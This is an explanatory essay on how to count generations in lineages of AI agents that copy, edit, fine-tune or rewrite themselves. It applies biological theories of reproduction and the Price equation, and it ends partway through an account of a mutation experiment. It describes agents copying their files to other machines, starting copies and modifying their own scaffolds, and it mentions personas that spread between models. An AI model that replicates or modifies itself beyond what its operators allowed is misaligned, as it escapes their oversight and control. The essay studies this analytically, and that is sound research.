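# Which events count as a generation in a self-copying AI agent lineage

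## What is a generation, and why is it hard to find one in an AI agent?

In biology, a generation is one step from parent to offspring. A woman, her daughter and her granddaughter make three generations, and a bacterium that divides begins a new one. Biologists commonly measure how often DNA changes and how fast a population adapts per generation. An AI agent is a language model together with the prompts, memory and program that let it act over many steps. Some agents can now copy their own files, rewrite them, or train new versions of the model they run on, and researchers have begun to describe these agents in evolutionary terms. To do so, they need to know which of these events is the step from parent to offspring.

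Suppose an agent runs on a freely downloadable model on its owner's server. On Monday it adds a page of notes to its memory file. On Tuesday it copies its files to a second machine and starts a second agent from them, while the first keeps running. On Thursday the first agent fine-tunes the second agent's model, which means training it further on new examples and so changing the numbers that make it up. On Saturday the first agent rewrites the program that provides its own tools and working loop, replaces the old version and restarts. How many generations have passed by Sunday?

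If a generation begins when a new agent starts, there is one, and it begins on Tuesday. If offspring must differ from their parent, there is still one, but it begins on Thursday, because the two agents were identical on Tuesday. If every lasting change begins a new generation, each agent is two generations away from Monday morning, the first because of its notes and its new program, and the second because of the notes it inherited and its training. Someone who looks only at the first agent's model sees no change all week.

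Researchers who study evolution in software have faced this choice before. *The effect of natural selection on the performance of maximum parsimony* describes an experiment in Avida, a digital world of self-copying computer programs. In that experiment, a step from parent to child counts as a generation only if it introduces at least one mutation. Avida users can also choose whether a division raises the generation number of the child alone or of both parent and child.

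Parts of that week already happen. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents at Northeastern University that run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They edit their own memory files, and they have installed an email system and written a startup script to fix a recurring fault. One of them, Flux, began in a conversation with another agent, Ash, rather than being set up by a human, and it is not obvious whether that makes Ash a parent.

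### The parts of an agent

The week is hard to count because an agent comes apart into pieces, and each piece can change or move without the others. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write an agent system as

Π = (Γ, {ψ}, {C}, {W}).

Γ is the architecture, the flow of control that links one or more working nodes. Each node has a language model ψ, a context C made up of its prompt and memory, and a set of tools W. A step of self-modification is a function that takes the current system, the record of its actions (τ) and the feedback it received (r), and returns a new system: Π′ = f(Π, τ, r). The step may change any of the four parts. Gao and colleagues number the successive systems Π₀, Π₁, Π₂ and so on. These numbers can't be read as a count of generations, because they go up with each task and the formula doesn't require a second agent to exist.

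In an agent like OpenClaw, these parts are stored in three places. The weights are the model's learned numbers, stored as a file. The scaffold is the program around the model. The identity files are small text files that distinguish one agent from another on the same model and scaffold. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists them: one file for operating instructions, one for persona and tone, one for the agent's name, others for what it knows about its user and for long-term memory, plus a log for each day and a folder of skills. Login credentials and transcripts of past sessions are stored elsewhere on the machine, and anyone who moves an agent has to copy the transcripts separately. So "a copy of the agent" can mean more than one thing. An agent built from the workspace alone has the original's persona and curated memory, but not the transcripts of its past sessions.

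*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 blog post, estimates that an agent's identity files take up about 50 kilobytes and the weights of a large model about 1 terabyte. The second figure, which assumes 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, is about twenty million times larger. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the identity files would upload in well under a second, while the weights would take more than nine days. The scaffold doesn't need to be transferred, since anyone can download OpenClaw from its public repository. Often the weights don't either, because many agents rent their model, sending text to a company's servers and getting text back. Such an agent can't access its own weights, but it can copy everything that distinguishes it from similar agents.

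An agent's parts can also be recombined. Among the agents that Bau Lab introduces, Ash and Quinn run on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira run on versions of Claude. Nous Research's *OpenClaw Migration* explains how to move an OpenClaw agent's persona, memory and skills into a different scaffold, Hermes. The persona file is copied unchanged, but the memory files have to be converted to another format. A persona can even move to a different model. *Persona self-replication experiment*, a post of April 2026, reports using fine-tuning, with help from another model, to transfer a persona from the weights where it first appeared to other weights "with decent fidelity". The post distinguishes several things that an AI might count as itself (the single running instance, the weights, the persona, the lineage, the whole scaffolded system), and self-replication would mean something different for each.

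This problem seldom arises with animals. Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, which passes on its structure when it is copied, from the interactor, which interacts as a whole with its environment and lives or dies there. *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) traces the history of the two terms. In a deer, the genes are replicators and the deer is the interactor, and one birth produces both a new set of genes and a new deer. In an agent, the running system is the interactor, but a computer can copy the weights, the scaffold and the identity files at different times.

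### What natural selection requires

The usual starting point for deciding what can evolve is Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, which reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject. In plain words:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
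2. Some kinds of individual survive and reproduce more than others (differences in fitness).
3. Offspring tend to resemble their parents in this respect, so that the descendants of successful individuals are themselves more successful than average (heredity).

While all three hold, the population will change.

The medium ground finches of Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, meet all three. Their beaks vary in depth, and a plot of offspring against parents in Open University course material shows that deep-beaked parents have deep-beaked young. A drought that peaked in 1977 favoured plants with large, tough-shelled seeds, which only birds with unusually large and powerful beaks could eat. Beaks on the island grew deeper on average between 1976 and 1978, according to the review *Fluctuating selection*. Heavy rain in 1983 brought back smaller, softer seeds, and within a few years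 selection had more or less reversed the change.

Lewontin's conditions are deliberately general, and they don't rule out a population of text files. He specifies no mechanism of inheritance, and he notes that a population would evolve whether offspring took after their parents through genes or through culture. He also includes molecules in a test tube. In experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, RNA strands copied themselves with the help of an enzyme, and mutant strands that copied faster took over. When a chemical interfered with copying, the ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes.

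But two of the three conditions assume that someone can tell parents from offspring. Differences in fitness are partly differences in how many offspring individuals leave, and heredity is a correlation between parents and offspring. A biologist studying finches can watch the nest, but an observer of an AI agent can't use the conditions to decide whether Saturday's rewritten agent is the offspring of Friday's agent or the same individual after some growth. Measuring elapsed time doesn't settle it either, because the resistant mutant's advantage was that it doubled twice in the time the ordinary RNA doubled once.

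### Why the count matters

The definition of a generation matters because biologists often measure evolution per generation rather than per day or year, and changing the unit can reverse a result. The clearest example comes from Lindsay, Rahbari and colleagues (2019), in *Similarities and differences in patterns of germline mutation between mice and humans*. They sequenced the DNA of mouse families, counted the new mutations in the offspring, compared them with human families, and expressed the mutation rate in three ways. The rates below are per position in the DNA and assume generations of 9 months for mice and 30 years for humans.

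| Unit | Human | Mouse | Mouse compared with human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per generation | 1.22 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.39 × 10⁻⁸ | about a third |
| Per year | 4.08 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 53 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 times |
| Per cell division | 5.67 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.07 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 times |

Mice mutate much faster than people per year, but not per generation. The choice of unit also affects which patterns we see across species. De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, collected estimates from across the animal kingdom and found that rates per generation all fall within roughly a factor of ten, although generation times vary about a thousandfold. Rates per year are therefore lower in species with longer generations. They leave open whether natural selection has acted on the rate per generation, the rate per year, or both.

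Generations are harder to define for agents because the same event could count as both a mutation and a generation. Suppose a line of agents makes 60 lasting edits to its files over two successive copyings. If each copying is a generation, the lineage has 30 mutations per generation. This reading agrees with *Personality Self-Replicators*, which treats an edit to the files as a mutation. If each edit is a generation, the rate is one mutation per generation by definition, so it gives no information about the lineage. The Avida rule has a milder form of this problem, since under it the rate can never fall below one.

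Heritability also depends on how generations are counted. Breeders and biologists predict the effect of selection with the formula R = h²S. S is how far the selected parents lie above their population's average, R is how far their offspring lie above that same average, and h², the heritability, is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. If the finches that survive to breed have beaks 1 millimetre deeper than average and h² is 0.7, their young will have beaks about 0.7 millimetres deeper. Such calculations work in the field. Grant and Grant report in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* that selection and inheritance together predict evolution in the short term, but not in the long term, because the environment fluctuates.

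R is a change over one generation, and biologists can estimate h² from the slope of the line when they plot offspring against parents. To draw that plot for agents, someone has to decide which measurements to pair. Pairing each agent with an exact copy of itself gives a slope of 1, which means perfect heredity. If each agent is paired with a fine-tuned copy, the slope will depend on the training. Pairing each agent on Monday with the same agent on Saturday shows how stable an individual is over time, which biologists call repeatability and distinguish from heritability.

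The third case is the speed of adaptation, which biologists measure either by time or by generation. The darwin measures change per million years, and the haldane measures change in standard deviations per generation. For some species, a rough estimate of generation length is enough. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022) assumed 25 years per generation, and switching to 20 or 30 years changed the inferred rates by only one or two percent. However, everyone agreed on what a human generation was, and only its length was uncertain.

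For AI agents, it is unclear even what kind of event counts as a generation. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare three mathematical models of evolution, including one in which agents generate and test variants of themselves. They measure speed by the number of generations a population needs, after its environment changes, to bring its lost growth down to a set level. When they apply the model to AI, a generation becomes one cycle of improvement to an AI model or agent. Twenty generations could then mean twenty edits to a memory file or twenty rounds of training, which involve very different amounts of work and probably of change.

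### Four candidate events

The week described above contains one example of each event that might count as a generation.

- A bare copy starts a second running agent from the files of the first and changes nothing in them. This was Tuesday's event.
- An edit changes the prompts, memory or scaffold and leaves the weights alone, as Monday's notes did.
- A training run produces new weights, as on Thursday.
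- An in-place modification is a change that an agent makes to itself and that leaves neither an unchanged original nor a second agent. Saturday's rewrite was one.

Training runs are the most varied of these. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) lists five ways a language model could reproduce, three of which involve training. In one, the parent writes a string of text that serves as a program for building and training a new model, and the child inherits only that string. In another, the parent also teaches the child with samples of its own output, which passes on part of its knowledge. In the third, the weights are copied and the copy is fine-tuned on a body of text that the lineage hands down and alters. The other two ways need no training. One copies the weight file exactly, and the other copies it with random changes made by a program that the weights themselves produce.

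The four candidates overlap because "edit" and "training run" describe which part of the agent changed, while "copy" and "in-place modification" describe how many agents are left afterwards. Monday's edit was also an in-place modification, because the agent saved its new notes over the old file and no second agent appeared. An agent that trained its own weights and overwrote the old ones would be doing both a training run and an in-place modification. Hintze's list has no entry for in-place modification, since in all five of its modes a parent produces a child.

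## What must an event do to count as reproduction?

Botanists have argued for decades over what counts as reproduction. When a strawberry plant sends out a runner that takes root and forms a new plant, the new plant can be counted as an offspring or as growth of the original, and the choice changes the original's measured fitness. The same problem arises when an AI agent starts a second agent from its own files.

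Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from something close to common sense. An event is reproduction if it meets three conditions:

1. A new individual comes into existence. In growth, an existing individual only gets bigger.
2. One or more particular individuals are its main cause. This leaves out things that arise without definite parents.
3. The new individual is of the same kind as its parents, in a broad sense of "kind". This leaves out waste and artefacts, such as a spider's web.

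He worded the conditions loosely enough to cover parts of organisms, groups of organisms and things that aren't alive. Tuesday's copy, in the week described earlier, seems to meet all three. There was one agent and then two, the first caused the second, and both were agents of the same sort. By contrast, a report that the agent writes for its owner would be an artefact. But biologists run into problems when they apply each condition to real organisms, and most of those problems also arise for agents.

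### Growth and transformation

Quaking aspens show how hard it can be to say whether something new has been produced. An aspen wood that looks like separate trees is often a set of trunks growing from one root system, with nearly the same genes in each. Pando, an aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks, according to *The Pando Problem*, an essay on individuality in AI systems that takes its title from the tree. Botanists call each trunk a ramet and the whole plant a genet, meaning a single genetic individual, so Pando is one genet with about 47,000 ramets.

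Several biologists have argued that only genets count in evolution, which would make the production of ramets a kind of growth. Their argument starts with an oak, which is one individual however many branches it has. An aspen is much like an oak with its connections underground, and whether we can see the connections shouldn't affect the count. A violet's runners are thinner than an aspen's roots and snap easily, but new violets form on them in much the same way. In 1977 the biologist Daniel Janzen went a step further, to dandelions that set seed without sex. Their seedlings carry the same genes as the parent plant, so Janzen regarded the scattered plants as one long-lived individual, "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots". He thought that scattering the parts works better than holding them together, given the resource that dandelions live on.

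If we count agents in Janzen's way, an agent that copies itself unchanged to a thousand servers is still one agent that has grown, so no generation has passed.

There is also no sharp line between reproduction and transformation, in which one thing changes another that already exists. Prions, which cause mad cow disease, are misfolded proteins that make other proteins of the same kind misfold too. Godfrey-Smith considers this a very dubious case of reproduction. The second protein, the supposed offspring, already existed with the same sequence of amino acids and got only its shape from the first.

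Some AI personas spread in a similar way. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on identity in AI systems, describes "spiral personas", short texts that push a model into adopting a persona, which then encourages people to circulate the texts. Like the protein, the model existed before it took on the persona. Thursday's training run was also a transformation, at least for the second agent, which had already been running since Tuesday.

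### Must offspring differ from their parents?

Janzen's count seems to assume that a new individual must differ genetically from its parent. Godfrey-Smith tests this principle on a dish of dividing, competing bacteria. A division without much mutation would count as growth rather than reproduction, and viruses would reproduce only when they mutated or recombined. Yet bacteria and viruses clearly evolve through this kind of copying, as the strains that multiply faster crowd out the rest. He concludes that reproduction, in the sense that matters for evolution, can't require genetic novelty. The principle would also make identical twins two parts of one scattered person, though his argument doesn't depend on how strange that sounds.

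The same argument counts against using the Avida rule from the last section as a definition of reproduction. A program that divides without mutating still produces a second program, which runs and divides in turn. Leaving out such births makes sense only if the goal is to count steps of change along a lineage.

In living things, sameness is a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith estimates that two cells in one human body, each 40 divisions away from their common ancestor, differ at about 144 positions in their DNA. The estimate uses a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per position per cell division and about 6 × 10⁹ positions, which gives about 1.8 mutations per division (1.8 × 40 × 2 = 144). Unstable, repetitive stretches of DNA may add some 50 mutations per division. A rule that required some genetic difference would therefore exclude almost no human cell divisions, but it would exclude many copies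 of agents, because a computer can copy a weight file without changing a bit.

On this view, the number of separate things matters, even if they are exact duplicates. The word "banana" contains the letter *a* three times, and philosophers would call these three tokens of one type. Reproduction makes new tokens. If some strawberry plants send out more runners than others, and the plants on those runners inherit the tendency, that is enough for natural selection. Someone may prefer to call runners a "reproduction-like" process, but then reproduction-like processes are enough for evolution.

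### Does anything physical have to pass from parent to offspring?

In a well-known account from 2000, the philosopher James Griesemer defined reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is the piece from which an offspring grows, such as a seed. Griesemer required the parent to supply some of the matter in its offspring, and he required the offspring to develop before it could reproduce in turn. He was objecting to theories that treat heredity as mere resemblance, because two things can resemble each other without either having produced the other. His definition would disqualify every copied agent, because when one computer sends a file to another, the receiving machine rearranges its own storage to match and no part of the first disk travels to the second.

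Godfrey-Smith replies with the example of retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. A retrovirus stores its genes as RNA. Inside a cell, it inserts a DNA copy of those genes into the cell's DNA. The cell later copies them back into RNA and makes the proteins for new virus particles. It builds each particle from its own materials, so barring accidental recycling, nothing in the new virus was ever part of the old one. Still, the parent's small variations reliably reappear in its offspring, and retroviruses evolve.

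He also describes a type of "jumping gene" that multiplies in two ways. When the cell copies its DNA normally, each new double strand keeps one of the old strands. When the gene jumps, the cell builds a new copy from an RNA template and uses none of the old DNA. It would be odd to count only one of these as reproduction.

Griesemer (2013) replied in *Scaffolded Development* that HIV does count as a reproducer on his account. By scaffolding he means outside help that lets a developing thing gain abilities it would otherwise gain more slowly or not at all. HIV gets such help from its host, and he argues that this creates material relations between parent and offspring that Godfrey-Smith's contrast between form and matter is too simple to capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives physical pairing between RNA strands as one example of these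 relations. It adds that Griesemer thinks his critic read too much into "material overlap", since Griesemer's main concern was that parents cause their offspring.

If the point of the requirement is that the original must cause the copy, then copied files meet it. A chain of physical events connects the original to the copy, and each bit in the copy has its value because of a bit in the original. The strict version of the requirement would imply that no software can reproduce, including the programs in Avida, whose evolution biologists have studied in detail. That seems a good reason to reject it.

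Requiring development is also too strict. An agent that starts with a complete set of files can copy itself at once, without developing first. Viruses barely develop either, as Godfrey-Smith points out, yet they evolve. Some agents would meet the requirement. In one of Hintze's modes of reproduction, the child inherits only a text from which someone must build and train its model.

It is harder to decide how much of the work a parent must do. Files don't copy themselves, so a program or a person has to copy them. Godfrey-Smith, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides reproducers into three kinds. Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, use their own machinery. Collective reproducers, such as animals, are made of parts that can themselves reproduce. Scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and chromosomes, rely on something else to reproduce them. People often provide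 the scaffolding. For example, every Red Delicious apple tree descends from one tree in Iowa, because growers kept taking cuttings.

An owner who copies an agent's folder to a new machine is in the grower's position. The agent is still the parent, since its files determine what the new agent will be like. If the owner writes a new agent's files from scratch, no agent is the parent. Between these lie cases like Flux, the agent that began in a conversation with Ash. Ash helped to cause Flux, but I would call it a parent only if something in Ash's own files or instructions shaped what Flux became. <br>

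### Files and running agents

An agent exists in two different forms, as files in storage and as a running process. Many organisms also alternate between forms. A leafy fern sheds spores, which carry one set of chromosomes instead of the fern's two. A spore grows into a small, flat plant that can feed itself. That plant produces sex cells, and when two of them fuse, a leafy fern grows again. A study of heredity should compare one leafy fern with the next, because comparing the heights of leafy ferns with those of the flat plants would reveal little about heredity.

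Godfrey-Smith's paper *Complex Life Cycles and the Evolutionary Process* (2016) treats reproduction as production combined with recurrence, meaning that one thing produces another and the original form eventually returns. The paper then compares life cycles by where multiplication, bottlenecks and sex occur.

An agent's cycle goes from stored files to a running process and back to stored files. Starting an agent and writing files for a new one are both production, but a form recurs only after both steps, so one generation extends from one running agent to the next. Counting each step as a generation would double the number of generations. In the earlier example of 60 edits over two copyings, the same agent behavior would then give a mutation rate of 15 edits per generation instead of 30.

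Multiplication can happen at either step. One set of files can start a thousand agents, or one running agent can write a thousand sets of files. A backup that nobody starts resembles a spore that never germinates. If an agent shuts down at night and restarts from the same files in the morning, one process has replaced another, but the number of agents hasn't changed. Some biologists prefer "multiplication" to "reproduction", and Godfrey-Smith sees one advantage in the term because it implies more than replacement.

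Bottlenecks matter because a change in a small starting package can affect everything that grows from it. A mutation in a fertilised egg passes to cells throughout the body, while a mutation in an adult's skin stays in a patch of skin. An agent that starts from a few short identity files goes through a narrow bottleneck, so one altered line in its instructions can influence all its later work. The bottleneck is much wider if the agent also starts with years of transcripts and logs.

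For collective reproducers, Godfrey-Smith rates how clearly an event is reproduction on three scales: the width of the bottleneck, how far the body sets its reproductive cells apart from the rest, and how well integrated the new individual is. In *Peter Godfrey-Smith*, a review of the book, O'Connor (2012) finds such scales helpful as a broad framework but doubts that anyone could place real cases on them. A single number can hide differences that matter, and adding more scales would make the scheme less simple. The scales are safer for comparing two copying events than for setting a threshold that every generation must pass.

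### Generations belong to a level

Godfrey-Smith allows reproduction at more than one level. If a herd of buffalo grows and splits in two, and we say that the herd was merely rearranged because only the buffalo reproduced, the same reasoning would imply that when a woman has a child, only her cells have reproduced. Reproduction at different levels can also follow different schedules. A cell normally copies its nuclear DNA once per cell cycle, while the mitochondria inside it, which descend from free-living bacteria, multiply and die on a partly independent schedule.

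The parts of one individual can have different family trees. Growers have propagated Pinot meunier, one of the champagne grapes, from cuttings for hundreds of years. Its growing tips have three layers of cells, and one layer carries a mutation that the others lack. Since every cutting includes all three layers, a cell from the mutant layer of a French vine is more closely related to a cell from the same layer of a vine in New Zealand than to a neighboring cell in another layer of its own vine.

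It is often hard to tell where one AI agent ends and another begins. Two agents may share only their weights, while one agent's memory may have passed through several models. The problem also arises in law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that a court has to know which AI did harm before anyone can answer for it, and that what looks like a single agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models.

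*The Artificial Self* lists several things that people might mean by "the AI". Four of them matter most for counting generations, and each can multiply while the others stay as they are.

| Level | What it is | What would add another one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The trained numbers of the model | A second weight file |
| Persona | A pattern of behaviour that prompts and training bring out | The same pattern appearing in another system |
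| Conversation instance | One chat, with its accumulated context | A new chat, or a branch from an old one |
| Scaffolded system | A model with its tools, prompts and memory | A second system running from copied files |

The paper also lists the succession of related models and the collection of all instances running on the same weights. *The Pando Problem* explains why these levels don't always match. One set of weights can support many characters, and fine-tuning can transfer a character to other weights, as in the persona transfer mentioned earlier. A persona's line of descent can therefore cross from one family of weights to another.

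Suppose a company releases a model in January and leaves it unchanged until June. Meanwhile, an agent that uses the model starts a second agent from its files, the second starts a third, and so on for ten steps. Each agent holds hundreds of conversations. The agents have gone through ten generations, while the weights have gone through none. Most of the conversations have no parent conversation, because a new chat starts from the model and the agent's files, but a chat that branches off from an earlier chat does have one.

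The unit that spreads may also be smaller than anything in the table. *The Artificial Self* suggests that a persuasive rhetorical move, or a way of expressing uncertainty, could spread across systems whose personas are otherwise different. Spiral personas seem less puzzling if the text is treated as the unit that spreads, since the texts multiply while the models that read them only change.

### The Price equation

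Once someone has chosen a level and decided who descends from whom, the Price equation shows how much of a population's change comes from selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the most abstract formalism in evolutionary theory. It requires only a trait and a record of descent, not genes.

Each individual in the starting population has a trait value z and a number of descendants w. Let Δz be the average trait value of its descendants minus its own. E denotes an average over the starting population, z̄ is the average trait value, and w̄ is the average number of descendants.

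An individual with w descendants contributes w(z + Δz) to the total of the trait in the next generation. Dividing the total by the number of descendants gives the new average:

z̄′ = E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄ = E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Subtracting the old average gives the change:

z̄′ − z̄ = (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The expression E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. So

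change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The covariance term measures selection. The other term measures transmission, meaning any tendency of descendants to differ from their ancestors.

Suppose there are four agents, and z is 1 for an agent whose instructions tell it to check its work twice and 0 for one whose instructions don't. Agents A and B have z = 0 and leave one descendant each, while C and D have z = 1 and leave three each.

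| Agent | z | w | Descendants with z = 1 if all copies are exact | Descendants with z = 1 if a third revert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean trait | 0.5 | | 6/8 = 0.75 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

Here w̄ is 2 and E(wz) is (0 + 0 + 3 + 3)/4 = 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by w̄ gives a selection term of 0.25. If every copy is exact, Δz is zero throughout and the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

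Now suppose that a third of the descendants of C and D lose the instruction. For those two agents Δz is −1/3, so E(wΔz) is (−1 − 1)/4 = −0.5, and the transmission term is −0.25. Selection is as strong as before, but faulty inheritance cancels it, so the mean stays at 0.5.

Inheritance can be quite poor without cancelling selection entirely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an individual of size 0.75 has three offspring with an average size of 0.85, and one of size 1 has four with an average size of 0.9. The larger parent's offspring are only slightly larger than the others, and the heritability is 0.2. The selection term is about 0.018 and the transmission term about −0.014, so the mean size still rises from 0.875 to about 0.879. Natural selection therefore doesn't need exact copying, and a fine-tuned copy that only loosely resembles its parent could still take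 part in it.

The equation can't be used to work out who descends from whom, because it is true by algebra for any record in which each descendant has one ancestor, even if the record is badly made. Suppose the two reversions happened after copying, when two of the new agents deleted the instruction. If only copying counts as a generation, one generation has passed, with a selection term of 0.25 and a transmission term of −0.25. If deletions count as well, two generations have passed. In the first, selection raised the mean by 0.25. In the second, each of the eight agents had exactly one descendant, so selection had no effect and transmission lowered the mean by 0.25. The agents are the same in both accounts, but the one-generation account shows no change in the mean, while the two-generation account shows a rise of 0.25 followed by an equal fall.

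Selection is also harder to analyse when it acts at several levels at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samir Okasha concludes that neither the Price equation nor contextual analysis, another leading method, separates the causes properly in every such case. For example, if a persona spreads because it suits a popular model, the Price equation alone won't show whether selection favoured the persona or the model.

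### Three questions for each candidate

The derivation needs three pieces of information, and an event can supply one without the others. This suggests asking three questions about bare copies, edits, training runs and in-place modifications.

1. **Does it make a new individual?** The answer depends on the level, and it determines who counts as a descendant. An exact copy can qualify.
2. **Does it add or pass on heritable differences?** An exact copy adds none but passes on all that its parent had. A mutation at the growing tip of an oak branch does the reverse of what we might expect from a birth: it adds a difference that the branch's acorns can inherit, although no new tree has appeared.
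3. **Can selection act on the result?** Individuals must differ in how well they survive or reproduce, and the difference must depend on something they pass on. A thousand identical agents give selection nothing to work with. Nor does it help if some of them leave more copies only because their servers happened to stay online.

Answering "no" to the first question may not settle the third. Arthur (2026) distinguishes growth from reproduction in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* and argues that Pando can adapt without producing offspring, by accumulating lasting changes.

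## Does a bare copy of the weights count?

If Pando can adapt without having offspring, an agent that copies its weights exactly may be able to have any number of offspring without its lineage ever adapting. In Hintze's table of the ways a language model could reproduce, the entry for copying the weight file reads "replicates; cannot evolve", because evolution needs variation and a perfect copy adds none.

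Other theorists treat exact copying as the ideal case. Richard Dawkins, who introduced the term "replicator", defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". He gave replicators three basic properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. A weight file has very high copy-fidelity. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* contrasts this approach with the less demanding one that Lewontin began and Godfrey-Smith developed, in which offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. Exact copies pass that test too. Godfrey-Smith notes that every degree of resemblance except 100% is enough for natural selection in some circumstances and too little in others.

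The two sides are answering different questions. Hintze asks whether the descendants of one model can keep changing, while Dawkins and Godfrey-Smith ask whether copying passes on existing differences. Passing them on is enough for selection if the models in the population differ from the start.

### Selection among exact copies

Suppose two agents run on different weights, and each makes only exact copies. One type, Fast, doubles in number every day, perhaps because its weight file is smaller and quicker to send. The other type, Slow, doubles every two days. The population starts with one of each.

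| Day | Fast | Slow | Fast as a share of all agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 89% |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 94% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 97% |

No copy differs from its parent, yet the population has changed a great deal. Selection has acted on differences already present in the population, which biologists call standing variation.

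Standing variation runs out, though. At the start, the average agent's type grows by a factor of 1.71 per day. By day 10 the average is 1.98, and it can never exceed 2, Fast's constant growth factor. Once the machines are full and some copies have to be deleted, Slow will probably disappear, leaving no variation for selection to act on. Another thousand generations of exact copying would not change the agents. Starting with a hundred different models would provide more variation, but the winner would still be one of the original hundred.

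So Hintze is right about a lineage that starts from a single model, and about any mixed population in the long run. But in the first ten days of this example, bare copying is reproduction with heredity, and selection acts on it.

The example follows a case that Godfrey-Smith uses to expose a gap in textbook summaries of natural selection. In his version, individuals of types A and B all split into two offspring of their own type, but A has a more efficient metabolism and splits sooner. To find each type's growth factor per day, λ, he uses a standard equation from population biology:

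1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x).

Here x is age in days, l(x) is the chance of surviving to that age, and m(x) is the number of offspring an individual has at that age. Every A individual lives for one day and then has two offspring, so 1 = 2/λ and λ = 2. Every B individual lives for two days and then has two offspring, so 1 = 2/λ² and λ = √2, or about 1.41. Godfrey-Smith considers this a clear case of evolution by natural selection.

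However, every individual of either type has two offspring. If fitness means the number of offspring per individual, as in Lewontin's 1980 summary, the two types are equally fit and their proportions should not change. The Price equation gives the same wrong result when applied one generation at a time. Let z be 1 for Fast and 0 for Slow. Over two days, a Fast agent leaves four descendants and a Slow agent leaves two, so w̄ is 3, E(wz) is 2, and the selection term is (2 − 3 × 0.5)/3, or about 0.17. That matches the rise from 50% to 67% in the table. Over one generation of each type, every agent leaves two descendants, so the selection term is zero. The fifth generation of each type has 32 members, but Fast reaches it five days earlier.

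When variants copy themselves at different speeds, counting generations can't replace measuring time. Godfrey-Smith's summary of natural selection refers to different *rates* of reproduction, measured against time. He also points out that in a population like ours, where people are born every day, an individual belongs to a generation but the population as a whole doesn't pass from one generation to the next.

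Godfrey-Smith's individuals split, so the parent is gone afterwards, but an agent that copies its weights usually keeps running. The generation count therefore depends on whether the parent's number goes up along with the copy's, a choice that Avida offers its users. If only the copy's number goes up, the 1,024 Fast agents on day 10 are between zero and ten generations away from the original, with an average of five. One of them is the original itself, ten are its direct copies, 252 are five generations away, and one is ten generations away. If both numbers go up, as they would for a dividing cell, all 1,024 agents are in generation ten, which doubles the average.

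A shift in the mix doesn't prove that a generation has passed. If a hosting company deleted every Slow agent on day 4, Fast's share would rise from 80% to 100% without any copying. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, in which a disease kills more of one type than another and neither reproduces. He regards such culling as part of natural selection but not as a full case of it.

### Copying weights with mutations

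If exact copying uses up variation, one remedy is to copy the weights with a few random changes, which Hintze also tried. In that experiment, the weights pass directly from parent to child, whereas in most of the study's experiments, training rebuilds them in every generation.

Each organism was a tiny language model with 10,761 weights. When prompted, it produced a text. Most of this was a program that loaded the parent's weights, changed some of them at random and saved the result as a child. The rest was a controller, a table of moves for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The child inherited the weights but not the text, so it had to produce its own. An error in the parent's text could affect how the child was built, but only changes to the weights were heritable. In biological terms, the weights were the genome and the text was the phenotype, the traits a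 genome produces.

The game consisted of 80 trials, and the ancestor's controller got 40 of them right. The sensors had a blind spot between them, so a controller could score at most 77.5% without memory, but could get a perfect score if it remembered what it had seen. An organism whose program worked had a fitness of 1.2ᶜ, where c was the number of successful trials, so each extra success raised its expected number of children by 20%. If the program didn't work, its fitness was zero. In every generation, Hintze filled each population's 100 places by drawing parents at random in proportion to their fitness.

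The four versions of the ancestor differed only in their mutation rate, the chance that any given weight would change during copying. Hintze ran 100 populations from each version for up to 5,000 generations. Multiplying each rate by the number of weights gives the expected number of changed weights per copy, which shows how different the four conditions were.

| Chance that a given weight changes | Average number of changed weights per copy | Share of copies with no change |
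| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 in a million | 1.08 | 34% |
| 30 in a million | 0.32 | 72% |
| 10 in a million | 0.11 | 90% |
| 3 in a million | 0.03 | 97% |

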